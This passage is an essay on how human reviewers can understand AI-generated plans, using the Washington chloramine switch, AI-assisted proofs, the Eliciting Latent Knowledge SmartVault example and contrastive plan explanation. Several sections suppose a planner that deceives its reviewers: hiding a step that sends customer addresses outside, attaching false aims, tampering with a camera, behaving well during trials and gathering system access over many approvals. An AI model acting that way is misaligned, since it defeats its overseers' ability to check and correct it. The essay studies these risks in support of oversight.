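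McKay's introduction provides the answer through the simplest case, p = 2. Each row of the group's multiplication table contains 1 exactly once, so if the group has an even number of elements, the table contains an even number of 1s. If a times b is 1, then b times a is also 1, so the 1s off the diagonal come in pairs. That leaves an even number of 1s on the diagonal, where each element is multiplied by itself, and these 1s mark the solutions of x² = 1. The lists in the general proof correspond to the pairs in the table. Hamami and Morris conclude that the puzzled reader had failed to reproduce the first planning decision, and that the small case corrects that failure. An AI planner could help a reviewer in the same way, by showing how the plan works on a case small enough to take in.

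### The same tree for a water supply

Washington's change of disinfectant fits the same kind of tree, with actions at the ends of the branches instead of inferences:

- Supply safe water that meets the new limit on by-products
  - Kill the germs at the plant
    - Dose the water with chlorine
  - Keep germs out of the mains without forming many by-products
    - Add ammonia, which turns the free chlorine into chloramine
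  - Limit the corrosion of pipes
    - Add lime to keep the pH high

The three actions are the same as in the earlier table of steps, but that table listed a high pH as part of the goal, whereas the tree gives the reason for it, which is to control corrosion. A reviewer who tries to reproduce this decision has to ask why lime should be enough to protect the pipes and, with luck, then asks whether it will still be enough once the free chlorine is gone. Lead was part of the reason for adding lime but not for choosing chloramine, so a reviewer who examined the whole tree was more likely to think about lead than one who examined only the argument for the switch.

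### What a reviewer should be able to do

The philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding why something is true as a set of abilities. A person who has this understanding can follow someone else's explanation, give it in their own words, and apply it to a similar case.

Following an explanation demands the least of the reviewer, who only has to read the planner's case for chloramine and agree with each point. A planner that writes well can probably get most reviewers to agree, whatever the quality of the plan.

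To explain in their own words why the plan should work, the reviewer has to put the text away and, for example, tell the city council why the water company wants to add ammonia. This exposes gaps in understanding that the reviewer doesn't notice while reading, as explaining did in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments.

Applying the explanation to a changed case is harder still. If the city drew its water from deep wells containing very little natural material, chlorine would form few by-products, and the main reason for the switch would largely disappear. A reviewer who can work this out understands how the reason supports the plan, whereas one who still calls chloramine "the safer disinfectant" has only memorised a phrase. Changed cases also make good tests for a legibility rule because someone other than the planner can invent them on the day, so the planner can't coach the reviewer beforehand.

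Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, takes a similar view of proofs. He thinks understanding a proof includes being able to justify each inference, but also being able to discover the proof and others like it. That is close to Hamami and Morris's rationality condition. It is a high standard, because a reviewer who met it for a whole plan could more or less have written the plan.

### Commander's intent

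Armies have long told people what their orders are for, because military plans often fail once an operation begins. In the U.S. Army, an order gives each unit a task and a purpose, and that purpose should support the purpose of the larger unit above it. The commander also writes a short statement of intent, which describes the purpose of the whole operation and the situation that should exist when it ends. The Army wants this statement to be clear to leaders two levels further down, so that they know the goals directly above their own.

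Suppose a company has orders to seize a bridge so that enemy reinforcements can't reach a town. It arrives to find the bridge in ruins and enemy trucks crossing at a ford upstream. Unless the soldiers knew the purpose of their task, they would capture a useless bridge instead of heading for the ford. Suppose the orders also tell a platoon to hold a hill from which nobody can see the bridge, the ford or the town. A platoon leader who knows the purpose of the operation will radio back and ask why the platoon should hold it.

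The ability to adapt matters less to a reviewer who approves a plan only once than to one in an arrangement like Drexler's, where monitors watch interim results and people approve revisions as the work proceeds. When a step fails and the planner proposes a replacement, a reviewer who knows the old step's purpose can judge whether the new one serves it.

Checking a plan's validity won't reveal a step that serves no stated aim, which is useful to notice in any review. If the table for the chloramine plan had a fourth row, in which the operators copy every customer's address to an outside computer, the plan would still be valid, because the addresses are available and copying them removes nothing that the goal requires. But a reviewer who tried to place the step in the tree would find no aim above it.

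Such a step either does nothing useful or serves an aim that the planner has left out. The omission may be innocent, since people leave out what they think is obvious. A neighbouring unit may need the hill, for example. But the planner may also have an aim that the reviewer would reject, or one that nobody gave it. The step is the same in each case, so the reviewer can't tell them apart by studying it more closely. The reviewer has to ask what the step is for, and hold the plan until there is an answer.

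Sometimes the step turns out to be clever. Avigad gives a proof that if two numbers are each the sum of two squares, so is their product. Avigad multiplies a² + b² by c² + d² to get four terms, then subtracts 2abcd and adds it back. This changes nothing and looks like wasted effort until the next line regroups the terms as (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)², which is a sum of two squares, as required. The mathematician George Pólya called moves like this "deus ex machina" and thought that authors should give readers a motivation for them.

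A planner can also attach a false aim to a step. It might list copying customers' addresses under "warn customers about the change". The reviewer can then trace the step to an aim and that aim to the goal, so only the rationality condition can help the reviewer catch the false aim. A reviewer who imagined trying to warn the customers would see no reason to send their addresses out of the building.

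### Proofs that people have checked but not understood

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. He had made the proof with the company's AI model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every inference.

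The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the next day and certified the proof after four checks. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, some written by outside contributors in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

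Computers have checked every inference in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis described in Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). Yet according to that article, the proof still had no complete human explanation on 25 November. People know what the hypothesis means, but mathematicians still have to work out most of how the individual inferences combine to prove it.

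Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted proofs by how well people had "digested" them. A proof about the flow of an ideal fluid ranked first, and it came with a readable paper as well as Lean code. A related proof about ordinary fluids came second. Its general strategy was clear, but the paper still needed a professional rewrite. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean, and Tao expected digesting it to take some time.

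*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) distinguishes a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use. Until recently the two usually went together, because a person could hardly write out a very long and intricate formal proof without some idea of why the theorem held. Now an AI system can write one without anyone knowing why the theorem holds. Similarly, a reviewer could assume that at least one person knew why a long, detailed and coherent plan should work when a human engineer wrote it, but can't assume this when an AI system did.

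Mathematicians disagree more about how disappointed to be without the explanation than about whether they want it. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) called the Riemann result amazing and looked forward to learning about the proof "as we collectively come to understand it", but still told students that understanding is the goal. In September, before the Riemann proof, Tao (2026) had warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to a major problem about fluids could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Avigad, writing in April, recalled that mathematicians had faced a similar situation before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computation to prove that four colours are enough for any map. William Thurston thought that the controversy that followed reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding" and had little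 to do with doubts about the proof.

Lean's rules cover everything that could make a proof wrong, so a proof that passes is right whether or not anyone knows why. A defender of step-level review could therefore treat the Riemann proof as a triumph, since everyone can rely on the theorem now and understand it later. No comparable set of rules exists for plans. Washington's plan passed the check of its steps, but the lead contamination still happened. Not knowing why a proof works deprives people of ideas they could have used elsewhere. Reviewers who don't know why a plan should work also lose one of their few ways of noticing problems that the step check doesn't cover.

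### Where the reconstruction can fail

Hamami and Morris accept that a reader who reconstructs a plan may arrive at one its author never had. On their account, the reader proceeds as if a rational planner had produced the proof, even though the author may have found it by luck or by following a faulty plan. The reader then constructs a plan that would justify the proof. The difference between the two plans hardly matters for a proof, and it may not matter for an honest error either, since a good reason for building a dam is good whoever thinks of it first. It matters more with an approval-seeking planner, whose actual reasons may differ from the rationale it gives. A reviewer who is good at finding purposes will tend to find one for almost any step, and so may help the planner persuade them.

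Hamami and Morris extend the "as if" approach to proofs by AI systems because, they argue, these look so much like human proofs. Their example, a short proof by induction from the 2022 language model NaturalProver, could pass for a page from a textbook, but seventeen million lines of Lean could not. They say they can only hint at how people will deal with AI-generated proofs, and the proofs of 2026 are much less like human work than their example.

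Even a readable explanation may describe a different argument from the one the computer checked. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes how Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that OpenAI's written proof of a result about fluids did not correspond to the Lean proof announced with it. A reader could have reconstructed the plan of the written proof, seen that Lean had accepted a proof of the result, and wrongly concluded that Lean had confirmed the written argument. A reviewer who reads a summary of a plan while a robot carries out the detailed version could make the same mistake.

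The reasoning may also be sound but rest on false beliefs. In 2000 a reviewer could have reconstructed the decision to rely on lime without finding a bad inference, and still have missed that the free chlorine was probably protecting the pipes. The rationality condition tests only whether the smaller aims follow sensibly from the larger one, given what the planner believes. When the reviewer shares a false belief with the planner, as nearly everyone in Washington did, the reconstruction turns up no problems and the reviewer becomes more confident. The tree still helps a little, because it shows which steps depend on each belief, and a reviewer with a list of such beliefs knows what to test.

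Length is probably the difficulty that will grow most. In *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) reports that Alpöge said his written proof was about 60,000 pages long, after first joking that it was more than 250,000. Reading it at twenty pages a day would take more than eight years. Alpöge suspects that most of it is unnecessary, so a rewrite may be considerably shorter, but a reviewer who must decide within days can't wait for one.

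One response is to understand only the top of the tree. Hamami and Morris say that readers normally begin there and have to ignore the details to see the main parts and how they connect. Avigad similarly describes modules, which are parts that people can understand and use without knowing what goes on inside them. He compares a reasoner to a worker who assembles a machine on a small table, fetching each component from the shelves as it is needed. This works well in mathematics, where a computer can guarantee the contents of every module. In a plan, a harmful step can be several levels below a sensible aim, and a reviewer who reads only the aim will miss it.

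Another option is to divide the tree among several people. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, argue that a group can understand something that none of its members understands alone, provided they can find and combine one another's expertise and examine their disagreements. They also hold that how much understanding is adequate depends on who needs it and for what. A chemist and a city councillor could each understand their own part of the chloramine plan well enough. But somebody still has to understand how the parts fit together. In DeepMind's test-writing experiment, the fault lay in the fit between correct tests and a program that passed them.

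Some reasoning may be beyond any reviewer of its time, however much help they have. Certain proofs by Euler and Gauss anticipated the methods of group theory, which other mathematicians developed later. Hamami and Morris point out that modern readers can give these proofs rational plans that Euler and Gauss could not have thought of. If a superhuman planner relied on ideas that people had not yet developed, nobody could reproduce its practical reasoning until they had. A strict version of this view would require reviewers to reject the plan in the meantime, however good it was. Hamami and Morris, however, expect people to say that someone understands a proof once that person has reconstructed enough of it, even if not all. How much is enough depends on the context, and they leave it to empirical research to find the threshold.

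In 2008 Avigad listed eleven abilities that people associate with understanding a proof. Hamami and Morris say their account explains five of these, such as giving an overview and saying why certain steps are natural. They assign two others to verification and the remaining four to general mathematical skill, and allow that their account may miss other kinds of understanding. They also don't require a reader to be able to say what would happen if parts of the proof were different, though they expect that an expert usually could. A reviewer in Washington could therefore have met their standard for every branch of the chloramine plan without knowing what would happen in the lead pipes once the free chlorine was gone.

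## The view that the reviewer must foresee what the plan will cause

Some people think that not knowing what would happen in the pipes is the only gap that matters for safety. They think plans are dangerous because of what they cause, and that steps and reasons matter only as evidence of that. They would prefer a harmless plan with a muddled rationale to a well-argued plan that poisons people. They conclude that a reviewer should approve a plan only if they can say what it will cause.

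People already make many decisions this way. A patient who agrees to an operation usually can't follow the surgeon's technique, but wants to know how likely they are to walk again and how long the pain will last. The view covers both honest errors and plans from a planner that seeks approval, since a reviewer who foresees the damage can reject the plan without finding out why it is bad. And when the steps are too complicated for anyone to follow, a person may still be able to judge the result.

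### Hearing a forecast, deriving it and adjusting it

Suppose an AI system proposes closing a road bridge for six weeks in summer for repairs. The bridge carries 8,000 vehicles a day. The system forecasts that 3,000 of them would take a nearby ferry and 5,000 would drive through a village, where traffic would rise from 4,000 to 9,000 vehicles a day. A reviewer can understand this forecast at three levels.

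At the lowest grade, the reviewer has heard the forecast and can repeat it. This is enough to reject a plan whose predicted results are unacceptable, such as 9,000 vehicles on the village's narrow main street. But the reviewer has no way of noticing if the forecast is wrong.

At the middle grade, the reviewer can derive the forecast from how things work. They add the bridge's 8,000 vehicles to the village's 4,000, subtract the 3,000 on the ferry, and check each figure. They might discover that the ferry has room for only 2,000 vehicles a day, so the village will get 10,000. This is the ability to use a theory, and de Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, equates that ability with understanding.

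At the highest grade, the reviewer can also say how the forecast would change if a condition changed. If high winds stop the ferry, all 8,000 vehicles will go through the village, bringing its traffic to 12,000. If the repairs overrun into September, the extra traffic will still be there when the children go back to school. The planner's forecast might be arithmetically correct and accurate for a calm summer, but the plan might still be bad because it depends on the weather. A reviewer at this grade also knows what to watch once the work begins.

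The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a similar idea from the philosopher Stephen Grimm. He compares a grasp of how something works to a "mobile" map, on which a person can change one part and see which others change. A mechanic who understands engines can do this even with an engine they have never seen.

Philosophers disagree about whether a planner could raise a reviewer's grade just by explaining the forecast. Myles Burnyeat held that a speaker can't pass on understanding in the way they pass on knowledge. Others point to easy cases, such as a colleague who arrives late and says "traffic". You understand at once why they are late, but only because you already know how traffic delays people. So the planner's explanation might let a traffic engineer derive the forecast, while a councillor could only repeat it.

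A reviewer who has only been told the forecast depends on whoever made it. Sometimes this is sensible, since anyone can check a weather forecaster's record without knowing any meteorology. But there is no such record for a plan unlike any before it. If the planner also supplies the forecast, the reviewer is trusting the system they are supposed to check, and the plan's safety depends on that system forecasting accurately and reporting its forecasts honestly.

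### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, is about how to get an honest forecast from an AI system whose plans people can't follow. Its example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with a camera and many devices for stopping thieves. The devices are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them.

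One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. People can't follow the more complicated sequences, but they can watch the predicted videos and say which ones look good. The developers train a model to imitate these judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos the model rates highly.

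This can go wrong even if every prediction is correct. A sequence of actions might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. The predicted video would accurately match the later camera footage of a diamond on its pedestal, but the reviewers couldn't tell from it what would happen to the real diamond.

The owner could install more cameras and have them watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is worth doing but don't want to rely on it, because a sufficiently capable system might get round all the cameras. They also consider it dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

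They would rather ask the system. To predict what the camera will show after someone tampers with it, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. If reviewers could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an honest answer, they could reject the plan without understanding the trick. The developers would add a second part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal calculations. But they can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the right answer.

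Two different reporters would do perfectly on those cases. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, for example, the direct translator looks up the points on the pedestal. A human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from the video and the list of actions. In easy cases the person would be right, so the two reporters give the same answers and training can't distinguish them. If the vault tampers with the camera in a way that no person could detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond has gone, but the human simulator says it is still there. Reviewers who consult a human simulator only get their own opinion back. Worse, if the people who label the training cases make any mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

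Christiano and colleagues consider several ways of collecting better training data and find a possible failure in each. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then records what really happened. The operator might exploit one of a hundred software flaws, and an observer might not think of that flaw. A reporter that imitates ordinary observers would then fail in training. One that imitates an observer who checks all hundred flaws would pass, but it would still miss a trick that relies on unknown physics.

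AI assistants could teach the operator more physics. But training a large model may discover regularities more efficiently than any process that people can follow, so the predictor could still use regularities that people haven't learned. In the worst case, the best model of the world might contain nothing that clearly corresponds to "diamond". The report doesn't claim that these failures are likely. It rejects a method if it finds one plausible case where the method fails, because it seeks methods that will still work on systems far more capable than people.

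### What researchers could get out of models by 2026

Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved a limit on what training by feedback can achieve, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the one the system itself rates most probable, whether or not it is correct. If the people grading the answers make mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, any system that performs as well as possible under all conditions will learn to give the graders' answers instead of honest ones. If the graders make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that imitates them.

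Their example is a system that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the labels fit both "Is this code correct?" and "Would the engineer call it correct?", and the answers differ when code has faults too subtle for the engineer to find. The theorem applies to training methods that use only a system's behaviour and do not favour one system over another that performs equally well. It does not establish how likely the bad result is, or rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues name as a direction for further research.

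Other researchers have tried to extract knowledge that a model is withholding. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The methods that worked best in every setting involved writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona within the model to disclose what it knows.

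Some methods read a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, from December 2025, describes models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. One of these trained models uncovered a secret word that another model had learned to hint at without saying. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Both learn to make the rebuilt version as close as possible to the original.

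Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor found the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model in 12% to 15% of attempts with these descriptions, compared with less than 3% without them. The descriptions sometimes include invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that they can't check the descriptions against the model's actual beliefs, because nobody can observe those. *Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs* reports that when researchers used a model to watch for reward hacking, descriptions of its activations were less useful than its written reasoning.

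Asking the model may work quite well when it has no reason to mislead. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimated models' underlying beliefs from large numbers of their responses. For the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the full estimate's predictive performance, though weaker models did much worse. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) is meant for harder cases. It trains a model under several levels of oversight so that, in use, the model can answer as if to an ideal evaluator. But the training includes no ideal evaluator, so the method depends on the model generalizing correctly from the levels of oversight it was trained under.

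In the tests with secret words and hidden motives, the researchers had planted the secret themselves, so they could tell when a method found it. If nobody could check a plan's consequences, a reviewer would not be able to tell an honest "yes, it's safe" from a simulated one. For now, these methods can give a reviewer reason to reject a plan, but finding no problem is only weak evidence for approving it.

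### Twenty links in a row

A reviewer who doesn't want to depend on the planner's answers has to derive the forecast, and derivations become less reliable as they get longer. Suppose a plan works through a chain of 20 causal links. The reviewer foresees each link correctly with probability 0.95, and a mistake about one link makes a mistake about another no more or less likely. The probability of foreseeing the whole chain correctly is then

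0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The table shows how this probability depends on the length of the chain and on how well the reviewer foresees each link.

| Chance of foreseeing each link | 5 links | 20 links | 100 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

To be 95% sure of all 20 links, the reviewer would have to be right about each one 99.7% of the time.

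The figure of 36% is often too low as an estimate of the reviewer's chance of foreseeing what matters, because many links don't matter. If a lorry brings the steel for the bridge on Tuesday instead of Monday, the reviewer's forecast was wrong but nobody is worse off. If only six of the 20 links affect whether anyone comes to harm, the chance of foreseeing all six is 74%. Mistakes also tend to occur together, for instance when the reviewer misunderstands how drivers choose their routes. This raises the chance of getting every link right (up to 95%, if all the mistakes always occur together), but when the reviewer is wrong, they are wrong about many links at once.

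Checkpoints help the reviewer find mistakes sooner. Suppose the reviewer divides the chain into four stages of five links, and after each stage looks at what has happened and makes a new forecast. Each forecast has a 77% chance of being right, so the chance of getting through all four stages without a surprise is still 36%, because the same link probabilities are multiplied together. But the reviewer discovers a mistake after five links at most, before building the rest of the plan on it. This only works if the reviewer can see what has really happened, which they couldn't if, for example, a vault held a fake diamond that looked real.

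The reviewer must also be able to correct the mistake. They can reopen the bridge if closing it fills the village with traffic, but they can't undo the harm to children who have already drunk water containing lead. It makes sense to put checkpoints just before irreversible steps and to ask for the most careful forecasts there.

The 36% figure may be too optimistic if the planner seeks approval. A reviewer who is right about 95% of ordinary links will probably do worse on such a planner's plans, since some of them look good only because reviewers misjudge them.

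### Effects that nobody listed

Side effects are harder to foresee because they usually come from links that nobody included in this arithmetic. The planner's forecast for the bridge might be right about every vehicle but omit the fact that the ambulance station is on the far side of the river.

Honest answers don't solve this problem, because someone has to ask the right question. The owner of the SmartVault might ask whether the diamond is safe and receive a truthful "yes", without learning that the vault has locked a cleaner inside. A broader question, such as "Will anything happen that I would object to?", would require the system to know what the owner objects to as well as what will happen. Christiano and colleagues focus on plain questions about concrete facts, and argue that honest answers to these may be enough to use AI safely.

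Reviewers can test the effects on a list one at a time, but no test shows that the list is complete. Even a mathematical guarantee covers only the outcomes written into it. A reviewer can do better by starting from the things people care about, because there are far fewer of them than effects. For the bridge, the reviewer might go through the village's school, shops, doctors and buses, and ask how each depends on the river crossing. The reviewer can also ask what else a thing does before the plan removes it, as reviewers in Washington needed to ask about chlorine. Both methods work better for someone who knows the place, so a resident of the village may find more side effects than a traffic engineer would, and in far less time.

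### Plans that people may not be able to foresee

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it is hopeless to require foresight for the most important plans. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he argues that a system more capable than people will consider options they never think of, and that its actions will take effect in a world that people only partly understand. If its plan achieves something people couldn't have achieved themselves, the plan must rely on at least one fact they didn't know, namely that these actions lead to this result. People therefore can't work out from what they know everything the actions will do.

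He compares such a plan to the correct design of an air conditioner, shown to people in the thirteenth century. They couldn't tell from it why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they don't know. He concludes that an AI system whose actions people could fully foresee would be "much weaker than humans in that domain".

The argument seems right about plans that depend on unknown science, but people may be unable to devise a plan for other reasons. A railway manager could foresee the effects of a better timetable quite well, even though finding it might take an enormous search, because the trains would run as they always have. Yudkowsky would probably reply that better timetables won't protect anyone from dangerous AI. He has in mind a "pivotal act", an action large enough to stop everyone else from building such an AI, and he believes no plan for one could be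 both powerful enough and simple enough for people to check. So the disagreement is partly about what people need AI plans for. A city that wants its bridges repaired, for example, would lose little by requiring reviewers to foresee a plan's effects.

Reviewers also don't need to foresee all of a plan's effects, only the ones that matter. This makes their task much easier if the planner is honest, but less so if the planner is trying to fool them.

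The main reply to Yudkowsky is that reviewers can insist on small plans. They approve a limited change in one place, wait, compare the results with the forecast, and then decide about the next change. Each forecast covers only a few causal links, and a mistake does limited damage. The reviewers also learn things they couldn't have worked out. Thirteenth-century villagers could run the air conditioner in an empty barn for a summer. By the end they would know that it cools the air and that it works badly on the hottest days. They could then adjust the forecast to new conditions without knowing any of the physics.

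Trials can miss a danger that is rare or slow. If something goes badly wrong once in a thousand uses, a trial of a hundred uses has only about a 10% chance of showing it. In Washington, the high lead readings came from a monitoring period that began eight months after the switch, so a three-month trial might have missed the problem. A planner that wants to mislead its reviewers could also behave well while the changes are small. And before calling a trial reversible, a reviewer has to predict that everyone will be able to undo it, which takes some of the foresight the trial was meant to replace.

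Small plans are also slow. Some useful actions have to happen quickly or all at once, and a company that checks each change may lose business to one that doesn't. Delay can also be dangerous. If the reviewers first close one lane of the bridge for a month to see how traffic changes, drivers keep using the other lane while the bridge still needs repair.

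## The view that the reviewer must know why the alternatives are worse

Much of what a reviewer learns about a plan can be judged only against the alternatives. Whether it is worth delaying the bridge repairs, for example, depends on what else the council could do. A plan forecast to send 9,000 vehicles a day through the village looks acceptable if every other way of mending the bridge would send 11,000, but careless if one of them would send 5,000. Defenders of contrastive understanding conclude that a reviewer should approve a plan only if they know why it is better than the alternatives.

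### What a "why" question leaves out

Someone once asked the American bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he supposedly replied that banks were where the money was. The questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than, say, bakeries. Philosophers call the alternative that didn't happen the foil, and questions with different foils need different answers.

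Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, uses the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than last year. It doesn't explain why India has one when an equally dry country does not, though the government's failure to store food might. On Lipton's account, the explanation has to be a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case where it didn't happen. Such a cause is much easier to find than a full list of causes, because one can ignore everything the two cases share, and it can be more useful. Someone whose car is belching black smoke needs to know why it is smoking rather than running normally. A complete account of the engine would help them little, since many causes of the smoke also make the car go.

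Khalifa points out that Bas van Fraassen and Lipton defend this view, although they disagree about whether a theory's ability to explain the evidence is a reason to believe the theory. Van Fraassen suggested that "why A?" can mean "why is A better than some alternative?", which is close to what a reviewer wants to know. The computer scientist Tim Miller brought the idea into research on explaining AI systems. According to *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025), Miller holds that people ask for explanations with another case in mind, such as a different plan, and that a good answer contains only some of the reasons.

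People who ask why seldom say which alternative they have in mind. In *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, Besch and Gerstenberg had people read short stories in which, for example, Sally opens a window and somebody asks why. The questioner might mean why Sally rather than Frank, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. People's guesses about what the questioner meant closely followed what other participants thought could have happened instead. This link was weaker in three of the four language models tested, and missing in the fourth. A reviewer who types "why this plan?" may therefore get a good answer to a question they didn't mean, and would do better to name the alternative.

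### A safer plan that the reviewer never saw

Suppose the plan for the bridge carries a 1 in 500 chance that a worker dies. The council's engineer has checked every step, can say why the repairs should hold, and has foreseen the effects, including this risk, which is normal for such work. So the engineer approves the plan. But the council has accepted ten times the risk it needed to. The planner could have proposed standing the scaffolding on the river bed instead of hanging it from the bridge, which would have cost the same, taken the same time, and lowered the risk to 1 in 5,000.

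The engineer would not have found this out by studying the plan for longer, because nothing in it is wrong. The steps, rationale and consequences are all facts about this plan, but the reason to reject it is that a better one exists.

The argument is stronger if the planner has aims of its own. Suppose that for each task, 50 plans would satisfy the reviewer, and the planner always picks the one that gives it the most access to the council's computers. The reviewer approves it because it is acceptable. After a hundred approvals, the planner could have a great deal of access that no reviewer would have granted had they known that 49 other plans would do the job without it. A reviewer who asks why a plan uses the payroll system instead of leaving it alone at least forces the planner to name an advantage that somebody can check.

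Comparing plans can also save work. If two plans of 500 steps differ in only 12, a reviewer choosing between them can concentrate on those 12. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* presents an algorithm that compares two robot plans and describes only the differences, partly to save the listener's time.

### Turning a question into a constraint

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, worked out how to answer questions of the form "why this rather than that?" by running the planner again. They first collected 168 questions from fifteen people who looked at plans in three settings. About 90% of the questions had this form, and the most common was why the plan included a particular action rather than leaving it out.

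The method uses the same kind of description as the table of steps for the chloramine plan, with preconditions, effects and a goal. Suppose a plan brings steel to the bridge by road, and the reviewer asks why it doesn't use a barge. A program turns this alternative into a constraint that the plan must use the barge. It adds a new fact, "the barge has made a delivery", to the effects of the barge action and to the goal, so that only plans using the barge are valid. The original planner then solves the altered problem. Another program confirms that the new plan is also valid under the original description, and the reviewer sees the two plans side by side, with their costs shown and their differences highlighted. The reviewer can accept either plan or ask another question about either one.

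The bridge example could illustrate this, with invented costs. The planner tries to spend as little as possible and proposes closing the bridge for six weeks and bringing the steel by road. The reviewer asks why it doesn't keep one lane open instead, and then, going back to the original plan, why the steel doesn't come by river.

| Cost in thousands of pounds | Original plan | One lane open | Steel by river |
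|---|---|---|---|
| Repair work | 900 | 1,500 | 800 |
| Steel delivery | 150 | 150 | 210 |
| Extra ferries | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Traffic control | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,750 | 1,160 |

Keeping a lane open costs £550,000 more, mostly because the crews have to work around the traffic. The reviewer now knows why the planner closed the bridge. That doesn't settle whether closing it is right, because the planner counted only money, and the council may think a quiet village is worth £550,000. But the reviewer can now put that choice to the council and tell it the difference in cost.

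The river plan turns out to be £40,000 cheaper. The barge costs more than the lorries, but it carries its own crane, so the council needn't hire one. A constraint only rules plans out, so if the planner had already found the cheapest plan, no constraint could have led to a cheaper one. The reviewer was about to approve a plan that was worse by the planner's own measure.

This also happens with real planners. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 constrained problems from random questions about plans for space station crews, lifts and stacks of crates. On the harder problems, many of the constrained plans were better than the originals, and one took about a third less time. The constraint had apparently steered the planner away from a part of the search where it was wasting effort. The median extra wait for an answer was under four seconds.

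An answer can also make the reviewer's suggestion look worse than it is. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019) describes a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move two pallets. In the original plan, which takes about 20 minutes, Jerry carries both pallets, while Tom drives away from a shelf with a pallet still on it. The user asks why Tom doesn't pick it up. In the new plan, Tom picks up the pallet and immediately puts it down again, because the added constraint required only that he pick it up. Jerry delivers it as before, and the whole job takes 23.5 minutes. When the user then insists that Tom deliver the pallet too, the plan takes 21.5 minutes. A reviewer who stopped after the first question would think that having Tom move the pallet adds 3.5 minutes rather than 1.5.

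### When the planner finds no alternative

The planner sometimes fails to find an alternative. In the experiments by Krarup and colleagues, it failed to solve 86 of the 840 problems in the time allowed. A reviewer who knew that no alternative existed would have an excellent reason to approve the plan, but a planner that stops searching early can show only that it found none.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) addresses this problem for hybrid systems, in which separate actions combine with quantities that change continuously, such as the speed of a car or the fuel in a generator. It answers questions in a similar way. A program changes the description to include the foil, and the planner tries again. But no procedure can decide for every planning problem of this kind whether a solution exists, so the reviewer learns little from a failed search. Sarwar therefore uses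 bounded reachability analysis, which checks mathematically whether the system could reach the goal within a set limit. If the check rules this out, the reviewer knows that no plan within the limit will work, though a longer one still might.

### What a comparison can miss

All these answers depend on the planner's description of the world, which Cashmore and colleagues explicitly assume is correct and free of uncertainty. A reviewer in Washington who asked in early 2000 why the plan used lime rather than orthophosphate would have heard that orthophosphate cost more and had no clear benefit. That answer would have accurately reflected what the planner believed, and it would have made the reviewer more confident in the wrong choice.

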